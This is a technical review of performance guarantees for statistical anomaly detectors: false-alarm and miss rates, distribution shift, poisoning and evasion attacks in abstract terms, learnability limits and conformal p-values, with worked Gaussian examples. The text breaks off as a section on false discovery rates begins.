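# Performance guarantees for anomaly detection under distribution shift and adversarial data

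## What an anomaly detector does and what a guarantee about it states

Anomaly detection means finding observations that do not fit a pattern of normal behaviour. Banks use it to catch fraudulent payments, network operators to catch intrusions, and factories to catch damaged parts. Recorded examples of anomalies are usually scarce and rarely cover the kinds that will appear in future. Most methods therefore learn a model of normal behaviour from data that are mostly or entirely normal, and treat departures from that model as anomalies (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, 2020).

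A detector gives each observation a numerical anomaly score and flags observations that score above a threshold. In this report, a higher score means a more anomalous observation, except where a method uses likelihoods, in which case a lower value does. One common score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to reconstruct normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as the score.

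The detector's false-alarm rate, or Type I error, is the probability that it flags a normal observation. Its miss rate, or Type II error, is the probability that it fails to flag an anomalous one. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Suppose that normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomaly scores follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.326 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 3.09 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but raises the miss rate to 54%.

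With 100,000 normal observations a day, even a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If 50 real anomalies also arrive, the detector catches 37 or 38 of them, so fewer than one alarm in 25 is genuine. People who have to investigate every alarm soon stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue.

### Capping false alarms first

The usual way to settle the trade-off goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The user caps the false-alarm rate at α, then looks for the detector with the lowest miss rate within that cap. This approach suits anomaly detection because a team with plenty of normal data can estimate the false-alarm rate but may have no anomalies for estimating the miss rate.

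If the team knew both the density p of normal data and the density q of anomalies, the best detector would flag the points where the ratio q(x)/p(x) is highest. In practice q is unknown, and one convenient assumption is that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. Then q is constant, and the best detector flags the points where p(x) is lowest. *A Neural Network Approach for Online Nonlinear Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2020) makes this link explicit. The assumption does not hold when an intruder imitates ordinary traffic.

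The standard example of a detector trained on normal data only is the one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999. Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, describe its geometry. A function φ maps every observation to a point on a sphere in a high-dimensional space, so that similar observations land close together. The method then looks for a flat boundary that separates the training points from the centre of the sphere and lies as far from the centre as possible. This boundary cuts off a small cap of the sphere, and the detector flags any new observation that lands outside the cap. If w is the direction of the boundary, ρ its offset and x₁ to x_T the training points, the method minimizes

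½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(λT)) · Σₜ max(0, ρ − ⟨w, φ(xₜ)⟩)

and flags x when ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is below ρ. The quantity ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is then an anomaly score with threshold 0. The sum in the formula penalizes training points that fall outside the cap, and the user's choice of λ puts an upper limit on their share. With 10,000 training points and λ = 0.01, at most 100 fall outside. This is a fact about the training sample. Future normal observations will fall outside at a similar rate only if they resemble that sample, and the sample is large enough.

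### Three definitions of an anomaly

Whether an alarm is false depends on how an anomaly is defined. The theory has three definitions, and the same observation can be an anomaly under one but not another.

Under the other-source definition, an anomaly is a draw from a distribution other than the normal one. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019) builds on Hawkins's classic definition, in which an outlier arouses the suspicion that it was "generated by a different mechanism". Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) formalize this idea in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, where a new point is an outlier if it did not come from P, the distribution that produced the reference sample. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the decision as a hypothesis test on a single observation x, with "x came from P" against "x came from some other distribution Q". Because the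 definition depends on the source of an observation, one of two identical readings can be an anomaly and the other not.

Under the low-density definition, whether a point x is an anomaly depends only on its value. Ruff and colleagues call x an anomaly if the density of normal data at x is at or below some level τ, chosen so that normal points rarely fall in regions of such low density. They note that some authors distinguish an anomaly (a dog among cats), an outlier (a cat of a rare breed) and a novelty (a cat of a new breed), but the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

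The top-tail definition depends only on the score. *Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2024) defines an observation as an anomaly if its score exceeds a fixed quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the score distribution at that moment.

Which sensor readings count as anomalies depends on the definition. If a machine's readings follow a standard Gaussian distribution while it is healthy, the 1% of healthy readings with the lowest density lie above 2.576 or below −2.576. If the score is the reading itself, the 1% with the highest scores lie above 2.326.

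| Reading | Machine | Other-source | Low-density | Top-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | healthy | normal | normal | anomaly |
| −2.8 | healthy | normal | anomaly | normal |
| 0.3 | faulty | anomaly | normal | normal |

Scoring each reading by its distance from 0 would make the low-density and top-tail definitions agree as long as the distribution did not change. But no score can make them agree with the other-source definition, because healthy machines sometimes produce rare readings and faulty ones often produce ordinary readings.

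The choice of definition also affects how useful a theorem is to its user. Under the top-tail definition with the 99th percentile, 1% of observations are anomalies on average, even in a plant where nothing is broken. Sun and colleagues count a false positive when their algorithm flags a score below the true percentile, so their bound on false positives controls how well the algorithm tracks the percentile. An alarm that sends an operator to a healthy machine still counts as correct if the score is in the top 1%.

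Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the low-density definition also has a weakness, because density depends on the units and coordinates used to record the data. For example, if response times in seconds follow an exponential distribution with mean one, the density is highest near zero, and the 1% of responses with the lowest density are those above about 4.6 seconds. A response of 5 seconds is then an anomaly and one of 0.001 seconds is not. If the logarithm of the same times is recorded instead, the 1% with the lowest density are those below about 0.009 seconds or above about 6.6 seconds. The two responses swap status, although both versions of the data contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can give any point any density, even when the model of the density is perfect. Their remedy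 is to state what prior knowledge makes one set of coordinates the right one.

### The parts of a guarantee

Many detectors come with no guarantee. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for streams of timed events because they don't control the false-alarm rate. To interpret a guarantee, a reader needs to know what quantity it bounds, what it assumes about the data, how certain the bound is, and which stretch of data it covers.

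A guarantee may bound the false-alarm rate, the miss rate, the number of mistakes, or the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Some detectors can abstain, meaning they decline to decide on an observation and usually pass it to a person. A bound on their mistakes means little without a bound on their abstentions, because a detector that abstains on everything makes no mistakes. For data with no probability model, the quantity bounded is usually regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the comparator, the best strategy in hindsight from a stated comparison class. If a detector makes 120 mistakes on a stream where the best fixed threshold would have made 100, its regret against fixed thresholds is 20.

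The most common assumption is that the data are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. A weaker assumption is that they are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability is enough to prove some useful bounds on the false-alarm rate.

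A guarantee on the false-alarm rate can hold on average over possible data sets, or with high probability for the one data set a team has. Suppose a team collects 999 normal scores and places its threshold at the tenth highest. If the scores are i.i.d. and continuous, the false-alarm rate is exactly 1% when averaged over all the samples the team might have collected. The rate for any particular sample is fixed, and it is above 1% in about 46% of samples and above 1.5% in about 7%. Bates and colleagues describe the average guarantee as one made to a population of researchers with different data sets, some of whom are unlucky. They also construct a stricter guarantee, under which the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit for at least a fraction 1 − δ of such researchers, with δ chosen in advance. The stricter guarantee can reduce detection power.

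A related mistake is to tune a classifier until its false-alarm rate on the sample is α and then report α as its true rate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) notes that the true rate of such a classifier can easily be much larger. In *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, Rigollet and Tong (2011) instead build a classifier from a finite collection of base classifiers so that, with high probability, its true false-alarm rate is below the cap and its miss rate is close to the lowest possible. This guarantee requires data from both classes.

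A bound may apply to each observation, to each phase of a stream, or only to the long run. A long-run false-alarm rate of 1% allows 99 days without false alarms followed by a day on which the detector flags everything. A per-phase bound rules out such a day if the day is its own phase, but it often does not cover the start of a phase. For example, Suk and Kpotufe bound the false-alarm rate of an OCSVM variant in the second half of each sufficiently long phase in which their algorithm does not restart. The bound applies at a slightly relaxed threshold and holds with probability at least 1 − δn, where n is the number of observations in the phase. If n is 10,000 and δ is one in a million, that probability is at least 99%.

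### When the data stop being i.i.d.

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a detector was fitted on and the distribution it is used on. It can happen once, as when a factory permanently changes its lighting. Drift is shift that unfolds over time in a stream, often gradually, as when customers slowly change how they shop. A change point is a time at which a stream's distribution changes abruptly. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) name new patches, devices and protocols as causes of change in monitored computer systems, and report that a shift in normal behaviour causes both false alarms and misses. They describe detectors trained only on normal data as immune to changes in abnormal behaviour. This is true of the fitted model, which never used anomalies, but the miss rate can still rise because new anomalies may score lower than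 old ones.

The Gaussian example illustrates how large the damage can be. The threshold stays at 2.326 while the mean of the normal scores moves. The last column assumes that the anomaly scores, initially centred on 3, move by the same amount.

| Mean of normal scores | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 normal observations | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 25% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 3,400 | 12% |
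| +1 | 9.2% | 9,200 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 240 | 43% |

In a stream of 100,000 observations a day, a rise of half a standard deviation adds about 2,400 daily false alarms and a rise of a full standard deviation adds 8,200, which operators will notice. A fall of half a standard deviation is harder to spot because false alarms drop by three quarters, which may look like an improvement, while the detector misses 43% of anomalies instead of 25%.

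A common measure of the size of a shift is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is about 0.20 between unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by 0.5. Because "the score exceeds the threshold" is an event, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most this distance. In the shifted example, this bounds the rate at about 21%, while the actual rate is 3.4%. The bound holds for every threshold and every shift of that size, but it is loose for most of them.

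A shift that moves all scores equally is a mild case, because it doesn't change how well anomalies rank above normal observations, and a new threshold of 2.826 restores the 1% rate. Real shifts can also spoil the ranking. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) tested industrial image detectors that score a picture by its distance from stored pictures of normal parts. Under changed imaging conditions, even normal parts scored high. The paper measured the effect by AUROC, the probability that a random defective item scores above a random normal one. In the conditions where a detector's AUROC clearly fell, the average loss was 20 to 45 percentage points, depending on the neural network that supplied the image features. Rebuilding the stored set from 16 normal pictures of each new setup recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss. For these shifts, the features still separated defects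 from normal parts, but the stored pictures were out of date. The repair requires someone to verify that the 16 pictures are normal, and new deployments rarely come with such a set.

### Attackers, and the word "adversarial"

An attacker can also change the data to make the detector fail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the fitted detector misbehaves. In an evasion attack, which happens once the detector is in use, the attacker alters an anomalous input so that the detector does not flag it. Vassilev and colleagues also note that anomaly detection in security needs very low rates of both false alarms and misses, so it can tolerate few errors caused by either attack.

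Theorems about poisoning usually limit the attacker by bounding the contamination fraction, the share of the data that does not come from the normal distribution. Contamination can also be accidental. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a machine that had begun to degrade, unnoticed, while engineers were collecting "normal" data from it. Suppose the OCSVM is trained with λ = 0.01 on 10,000 points, of which 200 (2%) are anomalous. At most 100 training points can lie outside the cap, so at least 100 of the anomalous points lie inside it or on its edge, and the detector will not flag new observations that look like them.

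Papers in this area use "adversarial" in at least three senses, and a guarantee for one may be worthless for another. In Suk and Kpotufe's work, adversarial data have change points at unknown, arbitrary times, with arbitrary jumps in the distribution, but nobody reacts to the detector. The data are i.i.d. between change points, so the detector can learn any phase that lasts long enough.

Raginsky, Willett and colleagues (2009) drop the probability model in *Sequential Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Noise and Limited Feedback*. The observations can be any sequence, including one into which an opponent has injected false data. Without a distribution of normal data, there is no built-in definition of an anomaly, as they acknowledge, and no probability of a false alarm. They measure their method by its regret, which compares its flagging mistakes with those of the best threshold chosen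 in hindsight. User feedback determines what counts as a mistake.

In the security literature, and in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, an adversary is a strategic attacker with goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the responses. A false-alarm guarantee that relies on i.i.d. data within each phase offers no protection against an attacker who picks inputs one at a time after studying the threshold. A regret bound for arbitrary sequences can still hold against that attacker but may not help much. If the attacker makes malicious inputs score exactly like normal ones, every fixed threshold either misses them or flags the normal traffic as well. The best fixed threshold then does as badly as the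 detector, so the regret stays small even though the intrusions go through.

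## Why missed anomalies cannot be bounded without assumptions about anomalies

A detector fitted only to normal data cannot have a guaranteed bound on its miss rate without assumptions about the anomalies. To cap its false-alarm rate at some low α, the detector has to leave most normal observations unflagged. If nothing is known about the anomalies, they may all look like these unflagged observations, and then the detector misses every one. More normal data would not help, because the argument holds even when the normal distribution is known perfectly. A guarantee on misses therefore has to restrict what anomalies look like or use data that contain some.

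### A floor under the two error rates

Let P be the distribution of normal observations, Q the distribution of anomalies, and F the set of observations that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is P(F) and the miss rate is 1 − Q(F), so their sum is

P(F) + 1 − Q(F) = 1 − (Q(F) − P(F)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance. The inequality holds because no event can have a larger difference in probability than TV. It also covers detectors that flag x with some probability r(x). Such a detector behaves as if it drew a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagged every x with r(x) > u. Each value of u gives a fixed set that obeys the bound, so the average obeys it too. The set where Q has the higher density reaches the bound exactly.

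In the earlier Gaussian example, with normal scores centred on 0 and anomaly scores on 3, the distance is 0.866, so the two error rates add up to at least 13.4%. In the next table, the anomaly scores move closer to the normal scores while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The last column gives the miss rate of the best possible detector, designed with full knowledge of both distributions.

| Mean of anomaly scores | Total variation distance | Lower bound on miss rate | Best achievable miss rate |
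|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.866 | 12.4% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 60.7% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 79.3% | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 95.0% | 98.7% |

As the anomaly mean approaches 0, the lower bound approaches 99%, which is the miss rate of a detector that flags 1% of all observations at random. If Q can be anything, no detector can guarantee a miss rate below 1 − α.

Even when P and Q do not overlap, a detector can miss anomalies if its designers don't know Q. Suppose a broken sensor always reports exactly 0.3, while healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian. A healthy reading equals 0.3 with probability zero, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows perfect detection. A detector that flags only 0.3 achieves this, but the team would have to know where the sensor will stick. If the stuck value is instead drawn at random from the healthy distribution, a detector flags it with probability equal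 to its false-alarm rate α, so for at least one stuck value the miss rate is 1 − α or more. The detector with a threshold of 2.326 never flags a sensor stuck below that threshold.

### Detection as a game against an opponent

*Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) treats detection as a game. The learner knows P exactly and chooses the probability r(x) of flagging each possible observation, subject to the cap α on false alarms. An opponent who knows P and r then chooses Q.

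An unrestricted opponent puts all of Q on the observation with the lowest r(x). A deterministic rule has to set r(x) = 0 somewhere, so the opponent achieves a miss rate of 100% against it. A learner who randomizes can hold the miss rate to 1 − α by flagging every observation with probability α, but this is no better than tossing a biased coin. If α is capped at 5%, the miss rate is 95%.

Randomization can help much more when the opponent has fewer options. Suppose normal behaviour has one common event with probability 90% and two rare events with probability 5% each, and the opponent must put all of Q on one of the rare events. If false alarms are capped at 5%, a deterministic learner can flag only one rare event, so the opponent uses the other and always avoids detection. A learner who flags each rare event half the time has the same false-alarm rate and catches half of the attacks. This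 works only if the opponent cannot predict the learner's random choices, and an intruder who can keep trying will soon succeed.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson limit the opponent by requiring a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q‖P) = Σ q log(q/p), between the anomaly and normal distributions. The reverse divergence, D(P‖Q), would restrict nothing, because the opponent could make it as large as required by giving almost no probability to one normal event. They prove that an optimal opponent needs to give probability to at most two events, which lets the learner find the best randomized rule by linear programming. In their simulated games with 50 events and a 5% cap on false alarms, neither randomized nor deterministic rules worked well when the required divergence was small. As it grew, randomized rules had clearly lower worst-case miss rates, until the divergence became large enough for the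 difference to disappear.

### When normal data are enough to learn from

In the game the learner knows P, but in learning theory it must also estimate the detector from a sample. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on this problem. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs that come from outside a model's training distribution. With a single normal class, it is the same task as anomaly detection.

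Their definition of learnability starts with a set of possible pairs (P, Q) and a class H of detection rules. Test data are a mixture of P and Q in which the share of anomalies is π. The risk R(h) of a rule h is its expected loss on that mixture. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A, given a sample S of n normal observations, satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

for every pair and every share π, where the infimum runs over the rules in H and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. Their impossibility theorem for the "total space", which contains all pairs and all shares, is short. Detection is not learnable there if H contains at least two rules that differ in which observations they flag.

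The proof relies on the share of anomalies, π, being unknown. The training sample contains no anomalies, so it provides no information about π, and the algorithm has to produce a rule that works for every value. The rule therefore needs a false-alarm rate close to the lowest in H, in case π is close to 0, and a miss rate close to the lowest in H, in case π is close to 1. A rule that never flags anything has no false alarms, and one that always flags has no misses, but no rule achieves both if P and Q overlap. In the Gaussian example with means 0 and 3, the best rule for an equal mixture misclassifies 6.7% of observations.

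This standard of learnability is stricter than most users need. It requires near-optimal performance for every proportion of anomalies, but a team with a fixed false-alarm cap may accept a detector that is far from optimal. A useful bound on missed anomalies could therefore still exist when the standard is not met. The sensor argument is more direct because it applies to any detector that respects the cap.

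Fang and colleagues also give a condition that is necessary and sufficient when the data space is bounded and only finitely many normal distributions are possible. For each normal distribution and every ε > 0, H must contain a single rule that works for every anomaly distribution that could accompany it, meaning that its risk on normal data and its risk on anomalies are each within ε of the lowest possible. If normal values lie between 0 and 1 and anomalies between 2 and 3, the rule "flag anything above 1.5" meets the condition, but no rule would meet it if anomalies could also fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

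It is not enough to assume that normal and anomalous observations never share a value. Suppose a factory has two million possible serial codes, of which an arbitrary half are genuine, and forgers use the other half. A perfect rule exists, but a team that has seen 10,000 genuine codes knows at most 1% of them and has no basis for telling the remaining genuine codes from forged ones. Averaged over all choices of the genuine half, the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate is at least 99% for any detector.

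Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger result. In uniform learning, one sample size must work for every pair in the set. Non-uniform learning relaxes this by letting the algorithm determine when to stop sampling. Even non-uniform learning is impossible if the only assumption is that P and Q have disjoint supports (roughly, the sets of values they can produce). No algorithm achieves an expected risk below π(1 − π) for all such pairs. With 10% anomalies, this bound is 9%, while a detector that never flags anything has a risk of 10%.

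The result also disproves the 2022 conference paper's conjecture that detection is learnable whenever H contains a perfect rule and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses a very simple class, the rules that each flag exactly one point between 0 and 1. As with the stuck sensor, a learner cannot tell from normal data which point to flag.

### Anomalies at a known distance

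The miss rate can be bounded if there is a known gap between normal data and anomalies. Suppose every anomaly lies more than τ away from the support of P. Garov and Chaudhuri use a detector that accepts an observation if it is within τ of some training point and flags it otherwise. No anomaly can be that close to a normal training point, so the miss rate is exactly zero even with very little training data, although too little data causes false alarms.

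To estimate how many training points are needed, divide the range of normal data into k cells, each at most τ across. A normal observation can cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no training point. With n training points, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most k/(2.718n). If one measurement covers a range of length 10 and τ is 0.5, there are 20 cells, and 736 training points keep the expected rate at or below 1%. With ten such measurements and the same τ, a grid has about 10¹⁸ cells, and the bound requires about 4 × 10¹⁹ points. Real data often occupy far fewer cells, but the team would need evidence of that before relying on a smaller sample.

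The number of cells is known in advance only if the spread of normal data has a known limit. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain uniform learning when this limit is known. They also show that without a known limit, no fixed sample size works for all distributions, although an algorithm with a stopping rule can still succeed.

They also replace the gap with assumptions about smoothness. If the normal density cannot change faster than a known rate and anomalies never share values with normal data, the density must fall to zero near the anomalies. A detector can then accept only regions of high estimated density and still flag few normal observations. Assuming that the support of P is convex is less useful. A detector that accepts only the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them, can flag nearly every new normal observation. This happens when nearly all normal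 observations lie exactly on a circle, because the hull touches the circle only at the training points.

A team cannot check any of these assumptions using normal data alone, because they all concern the boundary between normal data and anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real distributions have disjoint supports, because even slight Gaussian noise makes every value possible. An attacker who can place anomalies within τ of normal data also breaks the zero-miss guarantee. Some guarantees on missed anomalies in changing data streams depend on a similar margin.

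### Low density as an assumption about anomalies

As with the response times recorded in seconds or as logarithms, the choice of coordinates decides which observations have low density, so it amounts to an assumption about anomalies. If z = f(x) for an invertible function f, the density of z is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. Suppose parts land evenly over a disc of radius 1, and a sensor records each part's distance r from the centre. The density of r is 2r, because there is less area near the centre. The table compares r with r² and r⁴.

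| Recorded quantity | Density at distance r | The 1% of parts with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2r | r below 0.1 |
| r² | 1 | no such group, as the density is constant |
| r⁴ | 1/(2r²) | r above 0.995 |

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density constant in any number of dimensions. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points in the interior of the data space, some invertible map swaps the densities of the two points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Fixing the distribution, for example by converting the data to a standard Gaussian as some neural-network models do, therefore does not settle which points are anomalous.

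One remedy is to compare the normal density p with an explicit density q for anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If anomalies are uniform in r, then q is 1 and p/q is 2r. After a change to r⁴, the normal density is 1/(2r²), the anomaly density is 1/(4r³), and the ratio is still 2r. A detector that flags low normal density in a given coordinate, such as r or r⁴, is therefore optimal for anomalies that are uniform in that coordinate.

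Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated". The user chooses a reference measure μ, such as the uniform distribution over a box, and anomalies are the points in the region where normal data have low density relative to μ. They show that finding this region is equivalent to a classification problem with normal data as one class and samples from μ as the other. Because the user can generate samples from μ, they can train and test a classifier without any real anomalies. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, also use a synthetic second class and prove that their algorithm finds the low-density region as the sample grows.

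If anomalies follow μ, the miss rate is the probability under μ that the detector accepts a reading. Suppose healthy readings follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the detector flags readings beyond ±2.576, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If μ is uniform between −10 and 10, the accepted interval has length 5.15 out of 20, so the miss rate is 26%. If μ is instead uniform between −100 and 100, the same detector has a miss rate of 2.6%.

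A weaker assumption is that the density of anomalies is never more than B times that of μ. The miss rate is then at most B times the accepted share. For Gaussian anomalies with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and μ uniform between −10 and 10, B is about 8. The bound then exceeds 100%, although the detector misses only about 34% of the anomalies.

The game gives a different justification for low-density detectors, which flag the least likely events. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that this is the best deterministic strategy in the worst case if the opponent's options satisfy certain symmetry conditions. Without those conditions, it can be the wrong choice. In one of their examples, three events have normal probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85%, and the false-alarm cap is 10%, so the learner can flag either the 6% or the 9% event but not both. If anomalies produce the 9% event more often than the 6%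 event, flagging the 9% event catches more of them. Even where low-density flagging is the best deterministic strategy, its worst-case miss rate can still be 100%.

### A known cap on the share of anomalies

Unlabelled data that contain anomalies allow a miss guarantee without an assumption about where the anomalies lie. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, consider a classifier of insects that meets species absent from its training data, which they call aliens. The team has a clean sample of known species and an unlabelled sample in which a share π of the insects are aliens. Let F₀, Fₘ and Fₐ be the proportions of clean, mixed and alien observations that score at or below a given threshold. Since Fₘ = (1 − π)F₀ + πFₐ, the miss rate is

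Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − π)F₀) / π

and the team can estimate everything on the right from its two samples if it knows π. Suppose π is 10%, and 97% of clean scores and 88% of mixed scores are at or below the threshold. The estimated miss rate is (0.88 − 0.9 × 0.97)/0.1, or 7%. If the mixed figure were 89% instead, the estimate would be 17%. Dividing by π magnifies sampling errors, so rare aliens require large samples.

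The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a target q. With n observations in each sample, Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

With q, ε and δ all set to 5%, the guarantee is a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires about 315,000 observations in each sample when π is 10%, and about 35 million when π is 1%. In experiments on synthetic data with up to 10,000 observations per sample, the algorithm often fell short of its 95% detection target when both the sample and the share of aliens were small, but generally met it when both were larger.

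An upper limit on π is enough if aliens do not tend to score lower than known species. Overstating π raises the estimated miss rate, so the algorithm lowers the threshold and catches more aliens but also produces more false alarms. In the example, entering 20% instead of 10% raises the estimated miss rate from 7% to 52%. Understating π has the opposite effect, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee on misses holds even for a poor anomaly score, but then the detector must flag many normal observations. If the score carries no information, catching 95% of aliens means flagging about 95% of all observations. The theorem also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample, so it does not cover a species that arrives later or an attacker who changes tactics.

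### What a shift can do to the best possible detector

Cao and colleagues prove that, at every false-alarm rate, the lowest miss rate any detector can achieve is at least as high after a certain kind of shift as before it. Let X be the features of an image and Y its label, normal or defective. The shift changes the features to g(X, N), where N is a nuisance such as lighting that is independent of both X and Y.

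The proof simulates the shift. Someone with the original features could draw a random value of N, compute g(X, N) and apply any detector designed for the shifted features, with exactly the error rates it has after the shift. The shift therefore cannot improve the best trade-off between the two errors. If the shift applies the same invertible map to every image, a detector can undo the map, so the best trade-off does not change.

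In the Gaussian example with means 0 and 3, moving the threshold corrects for an offset common to all scores. If each score instead has its own random offset with a standard deviation of 1, the best miss rate at 1% false alarms rises from 25% to 58%. The total variation distance falls from 0.866 to 0.711, so the lowest possible sum of the two error rates rises from 13.4% to 28.9%.

With several features, random variation can raise the miss rate even when it is added only to a feature that defects do not affect. Suppose brightness and texture each have variance 1 among normal parts, with a correlation of 0.8, and a defect raises texture by 3 but leaves brightness unchanged. Brightness still helps detection because it predicts a normal part's texture. The lowest possible miss rate at 1% false alarms is about 0.4%. Adding independent random variation with variance 1 to brightness alone raises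 that miss rate to about 9.5%. For Gaussian features, Cao and colleagues show that added variation causes no loss exactly when ΣₙΣ⁻¹a = 0, where Σ is the covariance of the original features, Σₙ is the covariance of the added variation, and a is the change caused by a defect.

The theorem assumes that the nuisance is independent of the label. If a factory photographs suspect parts under a different lamp, the lighting carries information about defects, and detection may become easier.

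The limit also helps to diagnose a drop in performance. Cao and colleagues show that the best possible detector loses no more AUROC than the gap between it and the actual detector before the shift, plus the actual detector's loss that remains after the team rebuilds its set of normal reference images. Suppose a detector's AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.70 and rebuilding recovers 95% of the drop. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the best AUROC possible with the detector's features has fallen by at most 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.04. If the AUROC had instead fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, the same recovery rate would allow a loss of up to 0.21, and the team could not tell whether the shift had destroyed useful information.

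## False-alarm guarantees from exchangeable data and how a shift weakens them

Conformal inference, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can guarantee a detector's false-alarm rate with any anomaly score. The guarantee requires only that a new normal observation is exchangeable with a sample of earlier ones, so it holds even if nothing is known about anomalies or about how normal data are distributed.

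### Ranking a new score among normal ones

The team splits its normal data in two. It fits the scoring model on one part and keeps the other part, the calibration set, away from the model. If the calibration set has n observations and a new observation has score s, the conformal p-value of the new observation is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the observation when p ≤ α.

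The proof uses the rank of the new score among all n + 1 scores. If the new observation is normal, its score is exchangeable with the n calibration scores, so it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (highest) to n + 1. Without ties, a score of rank k has p = k/(n + 1), so the detector flags exactly the ranks up to α(n + 1), which occur with probability at most α. Ties can only raise p-values, so the bound still holds.

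The calibration set has to be separate from the training data because a model tends to give low scores to the points it was fitted on. Calibrating on those points would make new normal observations rank too high. The size of the calibration set limits how small a p-value can be.

| Calibration scores | Smallest p-value | Flagged at α = 1% | Flagged at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | scores above all 99 | nothing |
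| 999 | 0.001 | scores in the top 10 of 1,000 | scores above all 999 |

The proof does not depend on how good the scoring model is, so the guarantee does not limit how many anomalies the detector misses. With random scores and α = 1%, the guarantee would still hold, but the detector would miss 99% of anomalies.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With continuous scores, the false-alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. At α = 1%, the mean rate is 1% for both set sizes in the table, but the rate exceeds 2% for about 13.5% of sets of size 99 and only about 0.5% of sets of size 999.

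Bates and colleagues obtain their stricter guarantee, which holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, their main adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The adjusted p-values are valid at all thresholds at once, so a team can choose α after seeing the calibration data.

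### Many observations at once

In the earlier example, with 100,000 normal observations and 50 anomalies a day, fewer than one alarm in 25 was genuine even at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The false discovery rate (FDR) measures this problem directly, as the expected share of normal observations among those flagged, with the share counted as zero when the detector flags nothing.

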